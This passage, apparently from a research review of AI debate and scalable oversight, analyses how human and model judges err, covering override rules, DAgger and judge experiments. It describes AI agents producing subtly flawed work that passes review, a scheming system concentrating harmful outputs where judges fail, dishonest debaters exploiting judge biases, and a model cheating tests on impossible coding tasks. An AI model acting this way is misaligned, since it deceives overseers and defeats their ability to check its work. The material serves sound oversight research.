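| Before training | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| After one round | 1.9% | 51% | 26% |
| After two rounds | 0.5% | 98% | 49% |

The reviewer judges each kind of output the same way throughout, but the share of flaws she misses rises from 2% before training to almost half afterwards. A developer who still relied on the 2% estimate after training would underestimate the number of accepted flaws by a factor of about 25.

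Training has also made flaws much rarer. The reviewer wrongly accepted about 1% of all outputs before training and 0.25% after two rounds. Concentration alone doesn't make the agent worse, as long as reviewers prefer sound work to subtly flawed work.

Flawed outputs can become the majority if reviewers accept them more often than sound ones. Suppose reviewers accept 90% of subtly flawed outputs and only 80% of sound ones, perhaps because the flawed ones seem to have cleaner results. If there is one flawed output for every 50 sound ones at the start, flawed outputs outnumber sound ones after 34 rounds. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether some kind of flawed work on the task is more convincing than correct work. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be a serious risk for judgements such as how relevant an experiment is to a future system's behaviour, because reviewers can't check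 those judgements against a known answer.

They also expect some mistakes to be hard to spot because no human researcher would make them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that the test is for scheming. A reviewer whose experience comes from human work may not think to check the file name. The natural distribution then fails in another way, because the agent's mistakes rarely occur in it.

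Bowkis and colleagues argue for all this but don't measure how reviewers' miss rates change during training. They cite evidence that current models produce work that only looks successful. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. But they add that many errors of this kind are still relatively easy to catch.

### The digit game

The 2018 debate experiment with handwritten digits shows what an error rate on random questions can miss and why a change of distribution need not be harmful. Irving and colleagues trained the judge on randomly chosen non-black pixels, so these were its natural distribution. The pixels that the two debaters revealed were the induced distribution.

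The transfer bound would have guaranteed nothing here. If a digit has 100 non-black pixels, there are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six of them, and a debate produces only one. Yet the judge was right more often in debate than on random pixels. The honest debater chose half of the pixels to show the judge what the liar would have left out. The bound covers the worst possible choice of questions, which is hard to reach against an honest opponent.

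Liars did particularly well at passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, which nobody who had studied the judge only on random pixels would have expected. Irving and colleagues suggest that the rules may be responsible. An honest debater could easily refute an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have ink, but the rules allowed debaters to reveal only non-black pixels. If they are right, the weakness came from the protocol and the judge together, and a test of the judge alone couldn't have found it.

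The experiment is limited evidence about people because the judge was a small classifier, and the debaters found their moves by searching through possible games with full access to the judge, rather than by training. It shows that strong play can change the distribution of a fixed judge's errors, but not how large the effect would be for human raters.

### Mistakes that lead to new questions

Questions can also drift away from the natural distribution without an opponent or selection, because one wrong answer changes what comes next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyses this problem for a learner that imitates an expert, such as a program that learns to steer a car from a person's driving. The expert stays in the middle of the road, so the training data rarely include the view from the edge. A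 small steering error brings the program to that view, where it is likely to err again.

Suppose a task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. If the learner disagrees with the expert on a share ε of the situations that *the expert* encounters, its total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

T²ε.

This is because the learner's chance of departing from the expert's path at some point is at most Tε. Once it has departed, we know nothing about its accuracy, so it may incur the maximum loss on up to T steps. In some problems, the extra loss does grow with T².

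For example, a clerk might record whether a running total is odd or even, working out each entry from the previous one and slipping 1% of the time. If someone corrected the previous entry before each step, she would average one wrong entry in 100. If she relied on her own entries, a slip would make every later entry wrong until another slip reversed it. She would then average about 29 wrong entries in 100, by a formula that Ross and colleagues quote from earlier work by Matti Kääriäinen. With a slip rate of 0.1%, the averages would be 0.1 with correction and 4.7 without.

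If ε instead counts errors over the situations that *the learner itself* encounters, the extra cost is at most

uTε,

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For T = 100 and ε = 1%, the first bound is 100, which is useless because no task of this length can cost more. The second is 1 if u = 1. But u can be as large as T if a mistake is impossible to recover from, and then the second bound is no better than the first. Counting over the right distribution removes the penalty for unfamiliar situations, but not the penalty for mistakes that nobody can undo.

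The same problem arises when a review's later questions depend on earlier answers. If a developer measured H's accuracy only on the questions that arise when all earlier answers are correct, that figure doesn't apply to the questions that follow a mistake.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The developer trains the learner on the expert's examples, lets it act, and asks the expert what to do in each situation it reaches. The developer then adds these answers to the training data and repeats the process. With roughly T rounds and enough data, at least one of the learners does almost as well in the situations its own actions lead to as the best single policy would have done in the situations from all rounds. In their experiments with a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger worked better than earlier methods.

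The equivalent for oversight is to ask people the questions that the current debaters raise and train the stand-in model on their answers. This can make the model's answers closer to people's, but it doesn't correct people's own errors.

### What a safety case has to claim

Buhl and colleagues list good human input as a key assumption of their safety case. They require human answers, or a simulation of them, to reward correct answers reliably enough "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". This wording best fits the induced distribution, because the queries people judge are the ones that arise in debates.

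The evidence Buhl and colleagues propose would cover different distributions of questions. Trial debates would produce questions close to those the protocol itself produces, if the debaters play as well as those in the finished system. Comparing human judgements with known answers in mathematics would measure errors over another set of questions, and Buhl and colleagues warn that the results may not generalise to fields where nobody can verify the answers. They also list as an open problem what level of systematic error would be low enough.

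Limiting the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, and excluding those that require value judgements, is meant to reduce bias. This controls which questions start a debate, but not which leaf questions it ends with. A debate about how to store data efficiently could still end with the question of whether a particular shortcut is "reasonable", which requires a value judgement.

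The plan is to continue training during deployment, so that the debaters learn from the questions users ask. This keeps the training questions current, but each update may change what the debaters ask people, so an earlier estimate of H's error rate may no longer hold.

Even a correct estimate of H's error rate doesn't show how the errors are spread across debates. If H errs on 1% of all induced questions, it might be wrong about everything in one debate out of every hundred, and a scheming system might save its harmful outputs for those debates. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that each remaining error has the worst possible outcome. Their argument applies only where a small number of bad outputs can't cause unacceptable harm.

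### Reporting uncertainty when the questions drift

In the comments on UK AISI's online version of the safety case, Wei Dai worried that debates could expose people, or models of people, to unfamiliar inputs. They might give confused answers to a type of question they had never considered, or a debater might find an input that works on them like a jailbreak. Irving broadly agreed. He described an approach in which researchers assume that people are right most of the time on a natural distribution of questions, and look for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate's questions differ too much from that distribution.

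The transfer bound suggests a possible form for such a rule. Suppose people err on 0.01% of natural questions and a debate can tolerate an error rate of 0.78%. The verifier could then return an answer if C is at most 78, and otherwise report that it doesn't know.

This protects soundness without any knowledge of where H's errors are. But it requires an estimate of C, and thus some knowledge of the natural distribution, which Irving says we may not have. It also lets a dishonest opponent stop the verifier from accepting a true claim by steering the debate towards strange questions. Irving also pointed out that the protocol won't be competitive if the questions on which people most need AI advice are far from anything they normally judge and debaters can't connect them to familiar ones.

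Dai replied that this was exactly his concern, and that it was especially serious for philosophical questions. People deal with unfamiliar questions by reasoning philosophically, which is slow and may be hard for a model to learn. Irving had suggested formalising part of a subject. People would check the specifications while the questions were still familiar, and the protocol would then rely on those specifications instead of further human answers. Dai objected that nobody can quickly become confident that such a formalisation is right. In decision theory, for example, philosophers found flaws on closer examination in proposals that had looked good at first.

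Irving compared the situation to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works well within known limits. Even if people can't find the better theory, a debate might establish that a question lies outside the range in which anyone has tested the old one, and the system could decline to answer. He accepted that this would restrict what people could get from the system, which would be dangerous if safety depended on having the better theory. Dai doubted that we can identify the limits of philosophical theories as we can those of Newtonian physics. He also thought people easily adopt mistaken philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them, so human philosophy probably couldn't withstand much optimisation pressure from outside.

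Another participant in the discussion thought Dai was combining two problems. Some questions, in technical subjects as much as in philosophy, have a true answer that takes a lot of work to find. Others, including much of ethics and decision theory in this participant's view, have no true answer, and people have to decide through deliberation what they want. For questions of the second kind, H has no error rate under either distribution until someone specifies whose judgement counts as correct, and after how much deliberation.

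## Can a debater be allowed to challenge the human's answers?

In the protocols described so far, H's answer to the last question is final. If a debate about a false claim ends at a crossover trial that H misjudges, Bob, who attacks Alice's claim, loses even if he knows exactly what mistake H made. Irving proposes giving Bob a limited right to overrule H.

He starts with a computation N that would be safe if H made no errors, or perhaps only random ones. Real people also make systematic errors, so N isn't safe in practice. In a comment elsewhere, Irving points out that systematic bias can break the full computation before anyone tries to shorten it with a debate, but that a protocol robust to some kinds of systematic error might carry part of the load. The override rule is meant for errors in unknown places, since a developer can deal with known weak spots by other means. It has three parts:

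1. Bob chooses a classifier R, which marks every possible question as either accepted or rejected.
2. The rejected questions may make up at most a share ε of all questions, weighted by μ.
3. Whenever the debate puts a rejected question to H, Bob may replace H's answer with any answer he likes.

Irving claims that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her claim is robust to errors on an ε-fraction of questions. He gives no proof, but the reasoning is short. Assume G, so H errs only on a set W of questions with μ(W) ≤ ε. If Alice's claim is false, Bob can reject H's answers on exactly the questions in W and replace them with correct ones. The debate then runs as if H never erred, and Alice loses. If her claim is true, Bob can instead insert false answers in addition to H's own mistakes. To be sure of winning, Alice therefore needs an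 argument that survives wrong answers on a 2ε-fraction of questions, weighted by μ.

### Nine questions and three distributions

Suppose that ε is 1% and Alice's argument depends on nine true statements, all of which H judges correctly. Each of the nine questions has a weight of 0.4% under μ, so Bob can rewrite two answers (0.8%) but not three (1.2%). If all nine statements have to hold (an AND), Bob wins by rewriting one answer. If a majority is enough, he has to change five answers from "yes" to "no". Their total weight is 2%, which exceeds ε, so Alice wins.

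The same budget lets an honest Bob correct H. Suppose only four of the nine statements are true, but H wrongly accepts two of the false ones. Without the override rule, Alice would win the majority vote six to three. H's two mistakes together weigh 0.8%, which is within Bob's budget, so he can correct both, and Alice loses four to five.

Now return to the nine true statements and change nothing but μ.

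| Weight of each question under μ | Answers Bob can rewrite | All nine must hold | A majority is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2 | Bob wins | Alice wins |
| 0.0001% (10⁻⁶) | all 9 | Bob wins | Bob wins |
| 11.1% (μ is uniform over these nine alone) | none | Alice wins | Alice wins |

The second column also shows how many of these answers H could get wrong without violating G. When μ covers only the nine questions, a single mistake would put H's error rate at 11%, so assuming G means assuming that H is right about all nine. When each question has a weight of 10⁻⁶, H could be wrong about all nine and still satisfy G. The choice of μ therefore determines who wins, because it determines what the developer has assumed about H on these questions.

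So Alice can win only if the questions her conclusion depends on make up more than a fraction ε of μ. Otherwise, Bob can rewrite them all. Chen and colleagues avoid this by counting wrong answers as a fraction of the computation's own questions, as in the last row of the table.

Their suggestion of adding redundancy also works differently once Bob can override answers. Asking the same question in five wordings and taking the majority might help Alice, but asking several people doesn't, because R rejects the question whoever answers it. If each wording has its own weight of 0.4%, Bob needs three rewrites, with a total weight of 1.2%, to reverse one of the nine statements, so Alice now wins even if all nine have to hold. But if the original 0.4% is divided equally among the five wordings, three rewrites have a total weight of 0.24%, and the argument is easier to overturn than before.

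Li and colleagues prove a lemma that limits how much a favourable μ can help Alice. For every distribution over an argument's leaf questions, the conclusion can be reversed by changing a set of answers with a total weight of at most 1/ρ, where ρ is the fractional block sensitivity of the whole argument. So if the argument's questions have a total weight s under μ, Bob can always win with a budget of s/ρ. In the first row of the table, s is 3.6%. Since ρ is 9 for the AND and 1.8 for the unanimous majority, the formula gives 0.4% and 2%, the same amounts found above.

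An argument with three levels and a sensitivity of at least 4 at every step has a ρ of at least 64. Bob can then win with a budget of 1/64, or 1.56%, even if μ covers only the argument's own questions. If Alice also has to withstand H's mistakes, the limit on ε is about half that, 0.78%. The debate protocol of Li and colleagues reached the same limit when an adversary placed H's errors.

That protocol's limit on sensitivity needs no reference distribution, but it gives Bob no way to correct H.

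### A saved copy of Bob

Bob can't write R down as a list. If every question were a string of 100 bits, the list would need about 10³⁰ entries. Irving instead uses a device from cross-examination, a form of debate in which one side can question a saved copy of the other. The steps are:

1. The debaters receive the question x that they will argue about.
2. The verifier saves a snapshot of Bob's internal state. Irving calls this copy Cliff.
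3. The verifier draws questions from μ, asks Cliff whether he would reject each one, and checks that he doesn't reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate. Before a question goes to H, the verifier asks Cliff about it, and if he rejects it, Bob sets the answer.

The verifier restores Cliff from the snapshot before every query. If he could remember earlier queries, he might accept everything during the test and start rejecting once the debate began. Resetting also prevents him from accepting a question in one branch of the argument and rejecting it in another.

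The test takes many samples but no human time, since only Cliff has to answer. It has to be fairly precise, because in the nine-question example a Cliff who rejects 2% of questions could overturn the majority vote, while one who rejects 1% could not. Telling these two rates apart with 95% reliability in both directions takes roughly 1,700 samples. If ε is 0.01%, telling it apart from 0.02% takes roughly 170,000. The verifier also needs a way to draw questions from μ, and it may not have one when μ is the natural distribution.

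Even a precise test may give Bob too much freedom. If μ is the natural distribution and debate questions look unlike anything people normally ask, Cliff can reject every question that seems to come from a debate and still reject almost nothing in the test. Bob can then rewrite every answer that matters, so true claims would lose as well as false ones.

The order of play helps Alice a little. Because the verifier saves Cliff before the debate, Irving expects both debaters to know what he will reject. Suppose Alice has two independent arguments, each depending on a single question with a weight of 0.6%. With a budget of 1%, Cliff can reject one question but not both, so she uses the other argument. If she had to commit to one argument first, Bob could always defeat it.

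Irving himself has doubts about this version. Cliff has to work out which questions to reject anywhere in the argument before he has seen how Alice will break it down, and that could be very hard. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that when current models reason back and forth in a mildly adversarial way, their accuracy decays after a couple of turns. A model that can't follow a long debate is unlikely to be able to plan for all its branches beforehand.

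It might be easier to build Cliff up gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but different branches can lead to the same question. Suppose Bob splits his 1% budget equally between an argument's two branches, and both depend on a question with a weight of 0.6%. Neither branch's 0.5% is enough to reject the question, although a single classifier could reject it for both branches using 0.6% in total. Irving doesn't know how to divide the budget in such cases.

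His third doubt is about computing power. The claimed equilibrium assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, while real ones can only use classifiers that they can describe efficiently. This restricts a dishonest Bob, but an honest Bob may also be unable to describe all of H's mistakes. He should do best against biases with a simple pattern. If H misjudges most crossover trials, for example, Bob can reject every question about them, though he then incurs a penalty for all of those questions, including any that H would have answered correctly. If H's mistakes have no pattern, Bob may be unable to correct many of them. Irving's intuition is that "something meaningful can still be said, but not with confidence".

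### Questions that are rare under μ

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked which questions have an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors, and offered an analogy that suggests there are few. In the analogy, H is replaced by a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program will eventually stop. μ is uniform over programs, and the debate is about whether a particular program T stops. If Alice can't prove the answer herself, she has to rely on the oracle. But the programs relevant to T are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can reject the oracle's answers about all of them and win.

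This is the second row of the table, where each question had a weight of 10⁻⁶, and Dai is right that Alice loses there. But no protocol that relies only on H's answers and on G with the same μ could do better. T might never stop, with H right about every program related to T, or T might stop, with H wrong about exactly those programs. H gives the same answers and satisfies G in both cases, so the verifier has to reach the same verdict. The objection therefore applies to G with a very broad μ, whatever protocol uses it.

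Alice could try to make T's questions less rare by asking about many programs that behave exactly like T. Suppose T's code is 20 bits long and the machine ignores anything after it. Every longer program that begins with those 20 bits then stops if and only if T does. But only one in 2²⁰ programs of a given length, about one in a million, begins with those bits, so Bob can reject them all.

Random self-reducible functions are an exception. In the earlier example f(x) = 7x modulo 100, Alice can derive f(37) in a hundred ways, by subtracting the answer for r from the answer for 37 + r for each r from 0 to 99. Each answer appears in only two of these derivations. If μ is uniform over the 100 questions and ε is 1%, Bob can change only one answer. This spoils two derivations, but the other 98 still agree. Alice's argument still works because it uses the answers to all 100 questions, although the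 claim concerns only one.

Questions about evidence seldom have this property. To overturn a vote in which 66 of 99 papers support a claim, Bob has to reverse 17 answers. With ε at 1%, Alice is safe only if each paper's question has a weight of more than 0.059%, so the 99 questions together must make up nearly 6% of μ. A single research literature is unlikely to have that much weight among all the questions people normally receive. It may also fall short in the induced distribution, if that distribution combines debates on thousands of topics.

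Dai also asked whether Bob chooses the classifier after seeing the question under debate. In reply, Irving discussed how to set ε but did not address this point or the halting oracle. In the version with Cliff, Bob does choose it after seeing the question.

Bob has a large advantage if he sees the topic before choosing R. Suppose there are 1,000 possible topics, each with nine leaf questions of its own, and μ is uniform over all 9,000 questions. A budget of 1% then covers 90 questions. If Bob sees the topic first, he can rewrite all nine of its answers and defeat Alice on any topic. If he must choose R first, he can defeat her on at most 90 topics when all nine statements must hold, and on at most 18 when a majority is enough.

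An honest Bob with unlimited computing power would lose nothing by committing early, because H's mistakes don't depend on the topic of the debate. A real Cliff would find this much harder because he would have to know H's weaknesses on every topic at once. A Bob trained only to win would use his budget wherever it is easiest to win, which might be on true claims rather than H's mistakes.

A developer could instead define μ separately for each topic, as the distribution of questions that debates on that topic lead to. The 99 papers would then have plenty of weight even if Bob chose R last. But G would have to hold for every topic, including those on which people share a misconception.

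### Could an estimator block a question?

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, chooses which subclaim to pursue, so she largely decides which question reaches H. UK AISI's research agenda lists the related open problem of whether Bob, the estimator, could prevent questions that exploit systematic human bias.

The current protocol gives Bob a reason to go along with the bias. Suppose the debate reaches a false statement that H will wrongly call true. If Bob gives it a 1% chance of being true, Alice bets that his estimate is too low and earns 0.99. If he predicts H's mistake and says 99%, she can earn only 0.01. Bob therefore protects his reward by treating the false statement as true, and the same mistake can then affect his estimates for claims that depend on that statement.

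The proof of soundness doesn't help Bob challenge H's answers, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues define correct answers by what H says at the leaves. They show that Bob can find estimates that Alice can't tell apart from those answers, so his estimates may include H's biases. To block a biased question, Bob would need another source of information about where H is wrong.

Bob's right to block questions also has to be limited. An honest Alice is certain to win something in prover-estimator debate because a Bob who keeps lying will eventually contradict himself or H. If he could block any final question, he could tell consistent lies and then block the question that would expose them. A limit such as Irving's ε would prevent this, but the theorem would need a new proof to show how much blocking an honest Alice can withstand.

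Later work has not settled the question. In their July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still only hope for protocols that mitigate systematic errors in human input, and they cite Irving's post. In October 2026, Li and colleagues still treat H's answers as the truth at the leaves. But a protocol needs extra information about human judgement to get past Li and colleagues' lower bound, and a description of people's biases would be one kind.

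*Can we trust the judge*, an untested proposal on an online forum, suggests getting such information from a third AI system trained on data from classic psychology experiments. The system scores each subclaim on how likely it is to exploit a human bias. If the score is above a threshold, the system either withholds the subclaim from the judge or shows it with a warning and asks the judge to think again. The proposal expresses doubt that a model trained on short psychology tasks can reliably detect manipulation in long, free-form arguments, and calls for experiments that count both missed manipulation and false alarms.

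Unlike Irving's rule, this proposal sets no limit on how many subclaims the system may block, so false alarms could defeat honest arguments. Suppose the system wrongly blocks 10% of honest subclaims, independently of one another, and a blocked subclaim counts as unsupported. An honest argument with nine subclaims then survives only 39% of the time if it needs all of them, but 99.9% of the time if it needs a majority.

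## Where do human judges err in experiments?

The calculations so far assumed values for H's error rate. Experiments can replace some of those assumptions with measurements, but in most experiments people judge a whole answer or a whole debate, whereas the theorems depend on the error rate on leaf questions.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people who know an AI system's answer and must decide whether to believe it. They started from an encouraging 2022 report by Samuel Bowman and colleagues that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. Bowman's team suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

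Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of these attempts, all on exam-style questions from the MMLU benchmark. People who answered correctly sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and people did best when they sent none. The gain may therefore have come from a simpler strategy of answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest.

Suppose a model is right on 75% of four-choice questions, while a person knows the answers to 20% of them and guesses the rest. She scores 40% on her own. If she copies the model whenever she doesn't know the answer, she scores 80%, assuming the model is equally accurate on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't. She beats the model without finding any flaw in its reasoning, and her advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question she knows.

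The reanalysis can't show that conversation did harm, since people probably talked longer about harder questions. It also found no such pattern for questions about long stories that people had no time to read, where prior knowledge didn't help.

### Taking over the model's mistakes

For their experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose topics that few people have any knowledge of: contract law, evidence law, surgery, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, describes the first experiment in full. Each of 192 people recruited online answered four two-choice questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and could then change their answers. The model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, compared with the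 75% they would have scored by copying the model every time.

Participants erred far more often when the model was wrong. Each participant had one such question, and only 72 of the 192 got it right. The totals imply an error rate of about 18% where the model was right and 62.5% where it was wrong. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so the success owed little to the participant's scrutiny. In 40, or about one in five of the 192 cases, the participant drew contradictions out of the model or pieced the answer together from its replies.

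Half of the participants first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy of 73% was not significantly higher than the other half's 69%.

The main experiment gave people more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to answer 48 questions each. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, revised the probability, searched the web for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"; it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received a list of six AI-written questions to research. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance.

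Experts who reviewed the lists of suggested questions for the model's wrong answers thought only 39% of the questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer, so the lists were a weak form of help. In the first wave of participants, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse than those without them. The difference disappeared in the second wave, which had fewer people, somewhat different instructions and a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

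The paper gives no correlation between participants' errors, but its summary figures imply one. If everyone had the same 26% chance of erring on every question, luck alone would have spread their scores over 48 questions with a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points. In the group without the lists, it was only 4 points. Scores can be this similar only if people tend to fail on the same questions. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 between two participants' errors, or 0.5 if the published 4 points were rounded down from nearly 4.5. By the formula for correlated judges, even a very large panel would then be worth no more than about two independent ones. (The group with the lists had a spread of 6 points, so the same calculation reveals little there. Differences in effort or skill may have widened it.)

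Deference can explain this, but random error can't. If everyone had copied GPT-4, every score would have been 75%. Ten other people, who searched the web without seeing any AI answer, averaged 73% with a standard deviation of 12 points, and two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main experiment.

Deference to the model is a particularly damaging kind of input-dependent error. A judge who defers errs mostly on questions where the model errs, which are the only ones where oversight could have changed the outcome. These errors may harm a protocol almost as much as if an adversary had chosen where they occur.

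### When finding nothing makes people more confident

Web research made participants in both groups more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One, who had struggled with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search finds no contradiction. Suppose a judge starts out 75% sure that the model's answer is right, and that a search finds a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If she finds none, she should become about 80% sure. She will sometimes be wrong without being biased.

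The average over all wrong answers is better evidence. In this example, when the model is wrong, the judge finds a contradiction 30% of the time, which lowers her confidence to 33%. Her average confidence across all wrong answers should fall from 75% to 66%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. But the set had only twelve wrong answers, so misleading online material on some of these questions could also explain the rise.

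Either way, giving judges more time doesn't reliably reduce this kind of error. After twenty minutes of research, these judges were more inclined to accept the model's mistakes. This matters for any developer who defines the correct answer as the one people would give after more research.

### Judges with the wrong starting belief

In Recchia's experiments, participants confirmed a belief they had got from the model's answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) examined beliefs that people already held. It analysed 507 people's answers to questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and controlled nuclear fusion. The study classed participants as "grounded" if they believed a development had really happened and "erroneous" if they believed it hadn't. Each participant then chose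 between two more specific statements on the topic, read a three-round debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides, and chose again.

Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate. Nineteen people switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. In a consultancy condition, where participants could question a single AI system that argued for one statement, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

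Debate reduced the effect of a wrong starting belief but didn't remove it. After debate, 56% of the erroneous judges and 30% of the grounded ones chose the false statement. The overall error rate therefore depends on the mix of judges as well as the mix of questions. Carro and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of both kinds of judge, and sometimes discarded responses at random to get them. The resulting, roughly even mix produced a published error rate of 42% after debate. With the same error rates for each kind of judge, the total would be 32% if one judge in ten started with the wrong belief, and 53% if nine in ten did.

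Voting didn't solve the problem of shared beliefs. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote. Groups with a grounded majority were right 83% of the time, and groups with an erroneous majority 42%. Across all 72 groups, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, barely more than the 61% for single judges in a largely overlapping sample. Independent errors would have raised it to about 67%, though with only 72 groups the gap could be due to chance. Confidence helped somewhat in identifying mistakes, but a quarter of the judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 were still wrong.

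Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which no subject experts checked. In one published example, the statement labeled true is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the statement labeled false is that it funded research into such flights and later gave up on them. But the US government did pay for the development of a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the funding in 1971. A judge who knew this might have had a good reason to choose the statement labeled false.

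### Can a model judge stand in for a person?

Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges, prompting them to hold either the grounded or the erroneous belief. The table shows the share of correct choices before and after debate. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures in the last column are derived from the published totals.

| Judge | Started with the wrong belief | Started with the right belief |
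|---|---|---|
| People | 20% → 44% | 62% → 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% → 8% | 91% → 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% → 6% | 86% → 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 20% | 97% → 100% |

After reading the debate, two of the three models with the wrong belief became less accurate, whereas people with the wrong belief became more accurate. A developer who used Claude Sonnet 4 to predict how debate affects mistaken people would have wrongly expected it to make them less accurate. The models also followed the assigned belief much more closely than people followed their own.

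Without an assigned belief, the models posed a different problem because they often already knew the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before the debate and 79% after it, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

Discussion among identical models was another source of correlated error. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, those in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time, but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time, so discussion was more likely to correct a minority view than to corrupt it.

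These results are evidence against using prompts to make models imitate people. They are weaker evidence about models trained on many human answers, which Buhl and colleagues have in mind when they discuss simulating human input. The prompt also told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons, and they may have resolved that conflict differently from a person with a sincere belief. A model trained to imitate people would still need to pass the same test, by making people's mistakes before a debate and giving them up at the same rate.

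### Model judges that assign rewards

Developers may use model judges even if the models err differently from people, because training requires more verdicts than people can supply. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate improves such verdicts. In their experiments, a strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second copy of that model criticised or endorsed the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Every judge was a model, so the error rates don't apply to people.

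In the comparison condition, consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Performance was measured by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The table also shows how often the judge checked the solution for itself in a sample of cases where its verdict was right.

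| Proposer and critic / judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

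In the three pairings where debate helped, it lowered the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and left false rejections roughly unchanged. Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptances the more serious error in training because they reward flawed reasoning, while false rejections only withhold a reward.

Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge then became about as accurate as the critic. In the last two pairings the critic had no such advantage, and the judges checked less when a critic was present, often summarising its objection instead of testing it. As in Recchia's experiments, the judge's accuracy came to depend on the system advising it, although in the successful pairings this made the judge more accurate. The explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five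 pairings.

The error rate also depended on the instructions. A simpler prompt reduced the gain for the first pairing from 14.0 to 7.3 points, mostly by improving the judge's performance without a critic. An error bound for a model judge therefore applies to a particular model with a particular prompt.

### Earlier experiments with steps and debates

Few experiments have tested people on anything close to a leaf question. The research organisation Ought ran an early one, which William Saunders and colleagues described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). They wrote arguments of one to five steps for claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. This exposed some false claims, because participants found steps in the arguments for them implausible. But participants disagreed so often about single steps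 that Saunders and colleagues called the method brittle.

If a rater rejects a valid step 15% of the time, a valid five-step argument passes 44% of the time. A vote among several raters would help if their errors were random, but we can't tell from disagreement alone whether they made random errors or understood an ambiguous step differently.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports on complete debates between people, many of them members of New York University's debate team. Judges had to answer a question about a short story they couldn't read, using only the debaters' arguments and short quotations. They were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. The human data remain useful, though the results for AI debaters are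 now mainly of historical interest because the best one available was GPT-4.

With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. GPT-4 lied badly, and judges recognised its lies more easily than they trusted its honest arguments. Whether judges erred more by trusting the consultant or by doubting it therefore depended on the consultant's skill.

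Michael and colleagues examined every debate between people in which the judge was wrong, about two dozen. An error could have more than one cause. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument, and in 29%, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition. In a quarter, the judge ended the debate after one round, before either side could reply to the other.

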